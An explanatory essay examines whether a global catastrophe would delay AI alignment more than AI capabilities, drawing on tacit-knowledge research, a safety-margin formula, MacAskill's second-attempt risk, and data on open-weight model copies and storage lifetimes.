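# Would a catastrophe set back AI alignment more than AI capabilities? Written knowledge, know-how and what survives

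## Written knowledge, know-how and what an AI developer holds

A global catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could halt work on artificial intelligence (AI) for years or decades, though probably not every part of it for equally long. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, and the research that extends this. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and the research on how to do so. If a disaster delayed alignment more than capabilities, the survivors could rebuild powerful AI before they knew how to make it safe. They would have more time to prepare if capabilities were delayed longer.

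Whether a catastrophe would set back alignment more than capabilities depends partly on chips, electricity and money, and partly on whether the relevant knowledge is in files or in people's skills. Files can outlast everyone who worked on them, but an unwritten skill is lost when the last person who has it dies or forgets it. AI research depends on both, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a developer makes a model.

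### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make them in broadly similar steps.

Engineers first collect training data, mostly text, code and images, and write programs that filter it, remove duplicates and set the mix. Other engineers write the code that defines the model, essentially a very large mathematical function, and the code that spreads the calculation over thousands of specialised chips. This processing power is usually called *compute*. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat often, so researchers test their choices on small models and extrapolate.

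In pretraining, the main stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve the predictions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on rewards, which may come from human ratings, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much alignment work happens at this stage because it shapes how the model responds to instructions. Testers then run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. At release, some companies keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download.

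Nearly every step in developing an AI model leaves some record. The weights are stored in a file, the code and its change history in a repository, and prediction errors and hardware faults in training logs. Companies publish papers and reports, and keep franker documents for themselves. The gaps in this record are harder to see from outside, because the reasons for a judgement may never be written down. When the prediction error jumps in the middle of a run, an engineer may decide to wait instead of restarting from a saved copy. The log shows that the run continued, but possibly only the engineer knows why. Similarly, a researcher may read a hundred test transcripts and conclude that the score means little, but the report may give the score without the researcher's reasons for doubting it.

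### Codified and tacit knowledge

Unwritten know-how is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well while holding a mistaken theory of it. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside.

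Polanyi held that teachers can pass on such skills only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not put into words. He went further and held that all explicit statements depend on tacit understanding, since a statement carries no conviction for a reader who does not understand it. On that view, a research paper that survives a disaster is useful only to the extent that its surviving readers can understand it.

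In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguished two kinds of knowledge by how people can pass them on. Explicit or *codified* knowledge is information or instructions in words or symbols, which people can store and copy without any contact with the author. *Tacit* knowledge, or know-how, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as Carrigan quotes them in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007).

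The bracketed part of that definition combines two very different cases. Polanyi's cyclist belongs there, but Carrigan's example of Iranian centrifuge engineers does not. The engineers had plenty of written information about uranium centrifuges, yet they lost a number of machines before they worked out that assembly workers must wear fabric gloves, because a trace of sweat unbalances the rotor. That instruction fits on one line, but nobody had written it down for them.

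### The TEA laser

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) examined how much such gaps matter in practice, using a case in which success was easy to recognise. The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In gas at that pressure, an electric current tends to jump across in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA design avoids this by firing pulses too short for an arc to build up, across the laser's axis instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced the device in early 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

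In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed people at the seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. A member of Origin told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it.

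The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned the people who ran it, or exchanged staff with them. Four of the twelve links that Collins traced between laboratories involved somebody moving for a longer stay. But first attempts after a visit often failed and the builders had to go back, because the people with the working laser did not know what made it work. One scientist at Origin noticed, only because of his earlier experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone then thought insignificant.

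Contact with a source laboratory could also mislead. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratory that got stuck could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

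Every laboratory that passed on the skill had itself built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. This may be the study's most worrying finding for a field that has lost most of its members, because it suggests that well-read outsiders could not teach the skill.

There are reasons to be cautious about Collins's evidence. He chose experimental physicists because their know-how shows in their apparatus, and he says the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was so new that nobody had learned its tricks as a student. Competitors also withheld some of the knowledge that failed to spread, and one said that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. The papers were also improving. One later article gave scale drawings, instructions for making the special tools and manufacturers' part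 numbers. An American laboratory set out to build from it, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances and changed the electrode material as a result. The outcome was not yet known when Collins wrote.

AI also differs from laser physics in that a person who receives a model's weights has the model, while a physicist who read about the TEA laser still had to build one. So the study is relevant to building, repairing and judging AI systems, but much less to running them.

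A later case shows how long such a gap can last. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about 20 years, but Western laboratories, including Caltech and Stanford, could not reproduce them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they reproduced the result. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes only some of the 20 years to tacit knowledge, since Western scientists also suspected that the Russians had special crystals, or doubted the result altogether.

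### Not yet written, or impossible to write

Collins came to think that his early work had confused several kinds of tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three, which he had set out at length in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what the people around the baker accept.

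Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that they cannot, "as far as we can foresee", spell out the collective kind. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because each requires time with someone who already has the knowledge.

In AI work, relational knowledge would include training settings that nobody thought to mention and failed experiments that nobody wrote up. Somatic knowledge matters little to people who work at keyboards, but more in the factories that make their chips. A team's shared sense of when a result is solid enough to rely on, or which warning should hold up a release, is probably collective knowledge.

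Scholars dispute whether groups know anything beyond what their members know. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only people interacting, which he mistakes for a collective fact. If that is right, a few survivors of a team might retain a fair share of what it knew, but if Collins is right, their habits might no longer make sense without the group around them.

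In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Cowan, David and Foray object more broadly that much supposedly tacit knowledge is unwritten only because writing it down takes an expert's time and effort, and it is easier to ask while the expert is nearby. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, quotes their verdict that the notion of tacit knowledge has become "unproductively amorphous", and notes that people use "tacit" both for knowledge that is impossible to put into words and for knowledge that is merely hard to express.

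The objection works against loose use of the term and fits relational knowledge almost exactly, but it fits skill less well. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world from skill and competence. Someone who has read a complete manual can be well informed and still unable to do the job. Kimble reports a related difficulty raised by Paul Duguid. A text that explains how to use another text also needs explaining, so at some point the writer has to rely on a reader who already knows enough to use it.

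The two kinds of unwritten know-how need different protection against a catastrophe. Where know-how is unwritten because writing it down is a chore, a developer can record in advance why it made its decisions and what failed, and store copies in several places. Where know-how is hard to put into writing, documents do little, and the protection is to have more people who have it, in more places, with apprentices. The distinction only helps beforehand, because once the experts are dead, any know-how they left unrecorded is lost, even if they could have written it down.

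Some know-how falls between the two. Collins describes unrecognised knowledge, where an experimenter does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. The transformer in that TEA laser looks like an example. People can write such knowledge down once they recognise it, but until then no amount of spending on documentation will capture it. As a science matures, its practitioners come to recognise more of what they do, and eventually someone packages the procedure in a device that others can use without the skill. Shared software libraries for training models are somewhat like such devices, since they contain many fixes that engineers once had to know for themselves.

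### What a developer holds

The holdings of an AI developer run from the fully codified to the wholly tacit.

| Holding | How people copy it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the file; every copy is exact | All copies go, or nobody has hardware that can run them |
| Code | Copy the repository and the outside software it relies on | All copies go, or nobody can get the supporting software and machines to work |
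| Published papers | Download or print them; many copies already exist | Very wide destruction, or a lack of readers able to follow them |
| Internal documents | Copy the file, if the company grants access | The company's systems fail, or nobody with access survives |
| Individual skill | Work beside someone who has it | Death, a change of career, long disuse |
| Team routine | Move several members together, or bring newcomers into the working team | The team breaks up, even if every member survives |

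Internal documents are written down, but they may exist only on one company's systems, so a disaster that destroyed or cut off the company could mean losing them along with the staff. The same is true of model weights that a company keeps private, whereas the weights of a popular open-weight model are stored on many machines in many countries.

Team routines are also fragile because they depend on several people. In a review before a release, for example, each person knows what the others will check. One survivor could describe the review to strangers without being able to carry it out. By contrast, a single Moscow scientist, with some visiting back and forth, was more or less enough to bring the sapphire measurement to Glasgow.

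## The argument that a catastrophe would set alignment back more than capabilities

A disaster that killed many AI researchers but spared most computers would leave weights, code and papers behind, while the researchers' skills and their teams' routines would disappear. If alignment depends on skills and routines more heavily than capabilities do, alignment would lose more. That reasoning has four premises:

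1. Capabilities knowledge is mostly codified, and many copies of it exist.
2. Safety know-how, the practical knowledge people use to align, test and safely run AI systems, is mostly tacit, and few people have it.
3. Catastrophes destroy people and teams more thoroughly than they destroy records.
4. Lost know-how takes a long time to rebuild.

If all four premises are true, survivors could return to building powerful AI fairly quickly but would need much longer to relearn how to make it safe. Each premise depends on more assumptions than its wording suggests.

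### What each premise needs

Recorded knowledge helps survivors only if they can reach a copy. Published papers and open-weight models probably meet that condition. A company's private training code probably does not, because few people outside the company can copy it. Running old models would only keep capabilities where they stood before the disaster. Unless an open-weight model was already dangerous by then, somebody would still have to build a dangerous one, so the records must be good enough for new people to train a new frontier model. In one online discussion of recovery after a collapse, a commenter guessed that the most important algorithmic ideas would fit into a small book, if readers were willing to do a lot of grunt work to implement them. But reading alone was not enough for the laser builders in Collins's study.

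Training a model, like safety work, takes unwritten judgement, such as knowing when to wait out a jump in the prediction error. The argument therefore requires that safety work depend on such judgement more than training does, or that fewer people have the judgement safety work needs. The difference in numbers might be enough on its own. Suppose that 10,000 people know how to train large models and 300 know how to test them for dangerous behaviour (both numbers are invented). A pandemic that killed 95% of each group would leave 500 trainers and 15 testers, and the 15 might never find each other. The two groups would also have to be different people. In post-training, the same engineers may make a model both more useful and better behaved, so a survivor from that group would have both skills.

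Whether people or records suffer more depends on the disaster. A severe pandemic kills people but leaves files and machines usable, at least until the power fails. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, told a workshop in 2018 that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion generally does not harm people directly but would destroy pretty much anything plugged into the grid, including computers. Researchers would lose many of their machines but survive, at least at first. A nuclear war that hit cities would kill researchers and burn data centres together. In all these cases, teams are more fragile than their members, because a team can break up without anyone dying.

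Finally, "a long time" has to mean longer than capabilities take to recover. If survivors needed fifteen years to rebuild chip factories and five to train new safety researchers, the lost know-how would hardly matter. How fast people relearn a skill probably depends a good deal on whether anyone who has it survives to teach it, as the Moscow scientist taught the sapphire measurement.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them concerns chips, electricity or money. Survivors with complete instructions but no chips could not train a frontier model. People who expect a catastrophe to set capabilities back more than alignment usually start from this point.

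### How the two positions developed

Both positions come out of an older debate about whether a disaster that kills much of humanity, but not everyone, would matter much in the very long run. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), by Brian Tomasik, connected this debate to AI. Tomasik argued that disasters that raise the risk of war may speed up the race between nations to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. They would also leave less room for compromise. This mechanism works through haste and does not require any loss of knowledge.

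In 2015 Nick Beckstead came closer to the argument about know-how in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, which explained the approach of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He supposed that sustained scientific progress requires enough scientists with deep tacit knowledge of how to do innovative research, enough talented students to learn it from them, people who can turn the science into technology, and institutions that support all of this. Innovative science is strong in a fairly small number of places, so a catastrophe that hit those places hardest might stall it for decades. Beckstead also thought that, after a catastrophe, the risk of a superintelligent AI with the wrong values would be much higher if its builders were less capable and less thoughtful scientists, working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

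Beckstead also described the opposite argument, which he had heard in conversation, that a catastrophe might set industry back further than scientific and social progress, so a more mature civilisation would face advanced AI when it came. He did not accept this. He thought it very hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because nobody knows which work will be needed, and he expected much of the preparation to become easier as the technology drew near. But he thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge would matter whatever the technology turned out to be.

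Soeren Mindermann replied in the comments that extra time might improve those people and institutions. He added that someone who expected social progress to come too late for AI might even see a catastrophe as the only way to gain enough time. Beckstead accepted the first point but saw no clear reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. He had already admitted that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally. Neither offered a way to measure the two delays.

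Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, estimated a 50% to 88% probability that spending about $40 million on planning for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. A reader of an earlier draft objected that the calculation left out a possible benefit, because losing supercomputers would hurt AI safety research much less than capabilities research. The reply was that a loss of industry might turn out well in the long term, but that a society without industry could support far fewer researchers, who would be doing mathematics on paper.

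*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* (2022) proposed archives of alignment research and well-stocked havens where researchers could survive a disaster and keep working. Under that plan, a collapse might delay capabilities research by many decades, centuries or longer while basic theoretical work on alignment continued.

The forecast depends heavily on the plan. Somebody would have to buy the havens and partly populate them beforehand, then get the right researchers there in time. The residents would have to farm or fish enough surplus food for some of them to spend much of their time on research. Without havens, most theorists would presumably stop too. The forecast also covers only theory. Experiments on large models would end when the data centres lost power.

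One commenter on the 2022 post gave an economic reason for the same forecast. AI work needs far more capital than alignment work, especially when it builds on current methods, so a poorer world might be unable to continue it. A smaller population might also mean fewer AGI projects and less pressure to race. Another commenter gave the main reason to expect the opposite. They suggested that keeping the experts alive might matter as much as archiving their papers, because newcomers may not be able to pick up intuitions the experts had developed over years.

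The commenter who expected a shock to favour alignment also called such a shock one of the few remaining scenarios in which people could reasonably expect to survive AGI. Another person then asked why others should not worry that someone who believed this would try to cause a catastrophe. Nothing on either side of the debate justifies causing one. It would kill a vast number of people for a benefit that may not exist and could easily be a harm. The 2022 post starts its discussion of havens from the position that as many people as possible should survive, and the reader who raised the point about supercomputers was also anxious not to give anyone a motive to cause a catastrophe.

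The philosopher Will MacAskill took up the question again in *Rerunning the Time of Perils*, a draft he posted for comments on 16 December 2025. He says he wrote it in about a day, using AI wherever he could. MacAskill considers a catastrophe that sets technology back by at least 100 years after humanity has built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and survived. Civilisation would then have to develop and align advanced AI again.

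MacAskill thinks that a society rebuilding after a catastrophe would, by default, lack most of today's alignment knowledge. He expects model weights and code to disappear as unmaintained storage decays and old hardware fails. He also expects that a collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people would kill most alignment researchers and leave the rest focused on staying alive. He says skills such as small-scale farming would survive better, partly because so many people have them.

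MacAskill's pessimism about digital storage weakens the premise that capabilities knowledge would survive, because if weights and code disappear, much of the knowledge of how to build AI disappears with them. So it does not by itself show that alignment would lose more than capabilities. One commenter suggested that he compare how much AI knowledge and how much alignment knowledge the survivors would lose. The commenter thought that losing all alignment knowledge would be bad, but worse if the survivors still knew how to build highly effective AI.

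The same commenter later reconsidered, suggesting that if survivors were mainly short of compute, it might be better for them to keep the capabilities knowledge because it would make useful alignment work easier during the recovery.

### The safety margin

The difference the commenter asked about can go into a simple formula. Let Tc be the time until AI reaches a dangerous level, and Ta the time until alignment is adequate for that level. The safety margin is

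M = Tc − Ta

A positive margin means that alignment is ready before the danger arrives. A catastrophe adds a setback to each time: dc years to capabilities and da years to alignment. The new margin is (Tc + dc) − (Ta + da), which simplifies to

M + dc − da

Suppose, for illustration, that AI would reach a dangerous level in 4 years and alignment would be adequate in 6, a margin of −2 years.

| Invented case | Setback to capabilities (dc) | Setback to alignment (da) | Danger arrives in year | Alignment adequate in year | Safety margin |
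|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Records survive, teams do not | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Industry collapses | 10 | 3 | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Both fields stop for 50 years | 50 | 50 | 54 | 56 | −2 |

The four premises describe the case in which the margin falls to −4, while the commenters who stressed supercomputers and capital had something like the +5 case in mind. Alignment loses three years in both cases, so the disagreement is only about how long capabilities would take to recover. The 50-year case shows that a long interruption does not help or harm by itself, since equal setbacks leave the margin unchanged.

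The effect of a shock depends on the margin beforehand. With a margin of −2, the danger comes first even without a catastrophe, and a fall to −4 makes things worse but doesn't change the order. In a world with a margin of +1, the same setbacks of 1 and 3 years would reduce the margin to −1, so the lost know-how would have reversed the order. This may explain some of the disagreement. The commenter who hoped for a shock took a grim view of humanity's chances on its present course, so a large change looked like an opportunity. Beckstead guessed that civilisation was likely to be reasonably well prepared, and he was uneasy about "rocking the boat".

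The formula treats the two setbacks as independent, but they may not be. Opponents of a pause in AI development have argued that it would harm alignment research by forcing researchers to test their ideas on weaker models. The same would apply after a collapse. Suppose the last two years of alignment work need models that appear only one year before the dangerous level. In the industrial collapse case, those models appear in year 13, the danger arrives in year 14, and alignment is not adequate until year 15. The margin is then −1 instead of +5. Beckstead's point that preparation becomes easier as a technology gets closer has a similar effect, because it means years gained early are less useful than years gained late.

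There may also be no single dangerous level. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, developers need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the systems they build in the next stage are safe. On that view, each stage has its own margin, and a disaster that lengthened one could shorten another, for example if survivors spent decades without chips and then scaled up very quickly once they had them. The essay is about deliberate restraint, which is a much better way of making dc large because alignment researchers stay alive and keep working while developers slow down by agreement.

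### Setbacks of ten years and of a hundred

MacAskill's threshold of 100 years probably oversimplifies the question. One commenter suggested that a setback of even 10 years could force civilisation to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that disasters of that size might be more likely than larger ones. Another commenter agreed, and added that the key question is whether society falls back to before the critical period, however many years that takes.

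After a century, nearly everyone who had worked on AI would be dead, and few unmaintained machines would still run. The setbacks to alignment and capabilities would both be very long, and the gap between them would depend mainly on how fast people could rediscover each field.

After ten years the losses would probably be more uneven. Many files would still be readable and some chips might still work, but teams would have scattered, and researchers who had spent the decade growing food would be out of practice. The four premises describe these conditions, so the argument is most plausible for setbacks of about this length.

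They are also the hardest conditions to analyse. The commenter who proposed the shorter threshold pointed out that people would have to ask exactly how the disaster had set them back, not just estimate by how much. They would need to know which chip factories had stopped, which companies still had their internal documents, and how many members of a given safety team were alive and in touch with one another. The answer might be opposite for a pandemic and a solar storm that each caused a ten-year setback.

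The timing of the catastrophe also matters. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that the risk of all-out war will rise as the world approaches and passes through an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research. If so, war could come when AI systems were already close to a dangerous level and alignment work was unfinished. Survivors might then inherit models that needed little further development, so the setback to capabilities would be short unless the war also destroyed the chips.

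### The added risk of a second attempt

A catastrophe before AI reaches a dangerous level changes the margin for humanity's first attempt. MacAskill is concerned with one that comes later, when humanity has survived the first attempt and has to make a second. He calls the extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill again and again. His formula for it is

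added risk = (1 − p1) × q × p2

Here p1 is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, on the first attempt. The variable q is the probability that a setback forces a second attempt, given that humanity survived the first, and p2 is the probability of an existential catastrophe on that second attempt.

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a 5% risk on the first attempt, a 10% chance of a setback and a 20% risk on the second attempt. The second attempt then adds a risk of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019, or about 2%, which is about 40% of the risk on the first attempt. The figures are not estimates from data.

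By similar arithmetic, nuclear war looks more important than its direct risk of extinction suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord put that risk at about 0.1% over a century. If there were a 5% chance of a nuclear war that forced a second attempt, and that attempt carried a 10% risk, the possibility of war would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk, five times Ord's figure.

If a catastrophe sets alignment back more than capabilities, the effect appears in p2, the risk on the second attempt. The added risk in MacAskill's example is 2%, but it would be only about 0.5% if both attempts carried a 5% risk. The other three quarters comes from his assumption that the second attempt would be four times as dangerous. His main reason for assuming this is that he thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, and a fresh start would probably go less well because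 it would be closer to the average. Lost know-how is not his main reason, though he does mention that survivors might inherit dangerous technology without the safety culture that surrounded it. He also allows that the second attempt could be safer if the catastrophe acted as a warning and people built more cautious institutions.

Another commenter objected to treating the risk from the second attempt as independent of the first. Each attempt might be like flipping a fair coin, with a new risk every time. But the 5% might instead only express ignorance about whether alignment methods work, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails when nobody knows which. In that case, surviving the first attempt shows that the methods work, and the second attempt carries no such risk. MacAskill accepted this as a good point and agreed that the risk of repeating the attempt should be lower than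 the original figure.

The reply works less well if the survivors have lost their know-how. Success on the first attempt would show that alignment was possible for the people who managed it, with their skills and their teams. It would be somewhat weaker evidence that a later society could succeed with the papers but none of those people.

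## What surviving weights, code and papers preserve

The argument's first premise is that capabilities knowledge is mostly codified and widely copied. This fits open-weight models, papers and public code much better than closed weights, which a company keeps in data centres that it or its cloud supplier controls. The most widely copied models are also not the most capable, which matters a good deal for what survivors could do.

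### How many copies there are, and where

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026 the models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. The number of copies could be lower or higher. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automatic software test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds a year. But a company can also download a model once and install it on a thousand machines, and some people use other sites, such as ModelScope.

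About three quarters of those downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. At four bits per weight, a common form of compression, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) lists its files at 1.56 terabytes, nearly 400 times as much. Far fewer people have the disk space for it or a reason to keep it.

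An internet scan reported in *Silent Brothers* gives a better idea of where the copies are. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. Some were on home connections and others in large cloud data centres. The true number must be higher, since Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer unless its owner changes a setting. However, 36% of the machines appeared in the scan only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

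The machines are also concentrated in a few places. Virginia had 18% of the American machines and Beijing had 30% of the Chinese ones, so a war that hit a few regions could destroy a large share. But with copies in 130 countries, it is hard to imagine a disaster that would destroy them all and still leave anyone able to rebuild AI. SentinelLABS found that nearly everyone runs the same few model families, mostly in small, compressed versions, so those are the models most likely to survive.

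Developers of closed models do not generally publish how many copies of their weights they keep or where, and fear of theft gives them a reason to keep few. A pandemic could also leave every copy intact but no survivor with the access needed to unlock one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If every closed model disappeared, survivors would fall back on the best open one. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months.

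A newer comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives a similar figure. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

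The gap between open and closed models is wider on some dangerous skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, was as capable at cyber tasks as closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy access to. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between open weights and the best weights in existence is probably longer than the comparisons show. It also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), officials in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

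Losing all closed weights would set back the models survivors could run by less than a year of progress, provided they had the hardware to run the largest open models.

### How long storage lasts without power

A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The drive's own software refreshes the charge, but only while the drive has power.

JEDEC, which sets standards for the memory-chip industry, requires server drives to hold their data for at least three months without power at 40°C. VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power* includes a table that gives the minimum for consumer drives as a year at 30°C. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note advises customers to switch on idle drives every two and a half months and leave them running for at least three weeks. IBM gives similar advice and warns against backing up data to flash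 storage and then turning it off.

AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that a drive has to meet these minimums after its owner has written as much data to it as the maker allows over its whole life. A newer drive in a cool room should keep its data longer, though nobody guarantees how much longer. Closed weights are still at risk, because a company's working copies are probably on heavily used server drives.

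Tape lasts much longer. HPE promises up to 30 years for cartridges of LTO, the usual format for company archives, if customers store them as it recommends. Fujifilm claims more than 50 years. Both companies sell the tape, and the format is less than 30 years old, so their figures must come from accelerated ageing tests. Survivors would also need a working tape drive to read the data.

The table's figures for CDs, paper, DOTS and glass are rough, because they come from *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a self-described shallow dive. DOTS is a very stable tape that can hold digital data or pages readable by eye. Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass.

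| Medium | Lifetime without power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Server solid-state drive | At least 3 months at 40°C | Industry standard, for a worn drive |
| Consumer solid-state drive | At least 1 year at 30°C | Industry standard, for a worn drive |
| Hard disk | Longer than a solid-state drive; often needs clean-room repair after decades of disuse | MacAskill's judgement |
| LTO tape | Up to 30 years, or over 50 | Manufacturers' claims |
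| CD | Perhaps 50 years | Rough estimate |
| DOTS tape | 200 to 2,000 years or more | Rough estimate |
| Good paper | 500 years or more | Rough estimate |
| Archival film | Up to 1,000 years | Manufacturer's simulated ageing |
| Project Silica glass | 10,000 years or more | Rough estimate |

### Archives meant to outlast a collapse

The largest attempt to put software on a long-lived medium is the Arctic Code Vault of GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code. On 2 February 2020, GitHub took a snapshot of every active public repository (GitHub 2020). The Norwegian company Piql wrote the 21 terabytes to 186 reels of silver halide film on polyester, which are now stored in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The claim that the film will last 1,000 years is based on Piql's own ageing tests, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*.

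Most of the data is stored as tiny QR codes. According to GitHub, each reel also carries a human-readable guide to recovering the data. GitHub later added a "Tech Tree", a set of human-readable works about software, computers and the technologies they depend on, along with copies of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

The vault contains little about modern AI, though it would be very useful to a society trying to rebuild computing. The snapshot is older than every model mentioned in this section. It includes only the latest version of each project, without the change history that might explain programmers' choices. GitHub also left out binary files larger than 100 kilobytes, except in projects with at least 250 stars (users' marks of approval), which would exclude most model weights. Private code, including the leading companies' training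 code, was never eligible.

None of those limits comes from the film itself. At the same density as the snapshot, Kimi K3 would fill about 14 reels. The 2022 preservation post proposed preserving something much smaller, starting with a dataset of all alignment research that EleutherAI, an open research group, was compiling to train language models. The post suggested packing this into "alignment backup kits" and paying people around the world small grants to put them in secure places. It recommended a mix of media because the most durable ones are hard to read. Survivors could read paper unaided, but they would need advanced equipment to read Project Silica and might not regain the ability to read CDs before the discs decayed.

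Commenters on the post considered metal, but noted that cheap metals corrode and people melt down expensive ones. Stainless steel seemed a fair compromise, but one commenter pointed out that a millimetre of corrosion, which hardly matters in a beam, would erase lettering a tenth of a millimetre deep.

### Decay against copying

MacAskill forecasts that weights and code would disappear because digital storage needs so much upkeep. Nearly all alignment work exists only as digital files. Data centres depend on cooling, fire suppression and regular maintenance, which would stop if the grid were down for years. The specialised archives would survive longer but need equipment that a collapsed society is unlikely to have.

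One commenter on his draft was more optimistic. A single device does not last long, but copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so people can keep moving the data to new devices indefinitely. The commenter compared this to DNA, which has survived for a very long time although every body that carries it dies. The information would disappear only if a disaster stopped people from making memory sticks and computers for long enough that all the existing copies decayed.

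The engineering evidence, though limited, supports the commenter. An Intel technical note on solid-state drives gives the example of a memory chip that holds data for one year, and will keep it indefinitely if somebody rewrites it at least once a year. Large files are not much harder to preserve. A Fujifilm tape cartridge holds 40 terabytes, enough for 25 copies of Kimi K3, and at the stated speed the drive would write each copy in a little over an hour.

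But people who are short of electricity will copy what they need, such as medical references, maps and farming manuals. They are unlikely to copy a file of 2.8 trillion numbers that no local machine can run. Alignment papers might survive better, but only because they take up so little space that nobody would bother to delete them. The commenter accepted that the whole argument depends on how hard and how common the copying would be.

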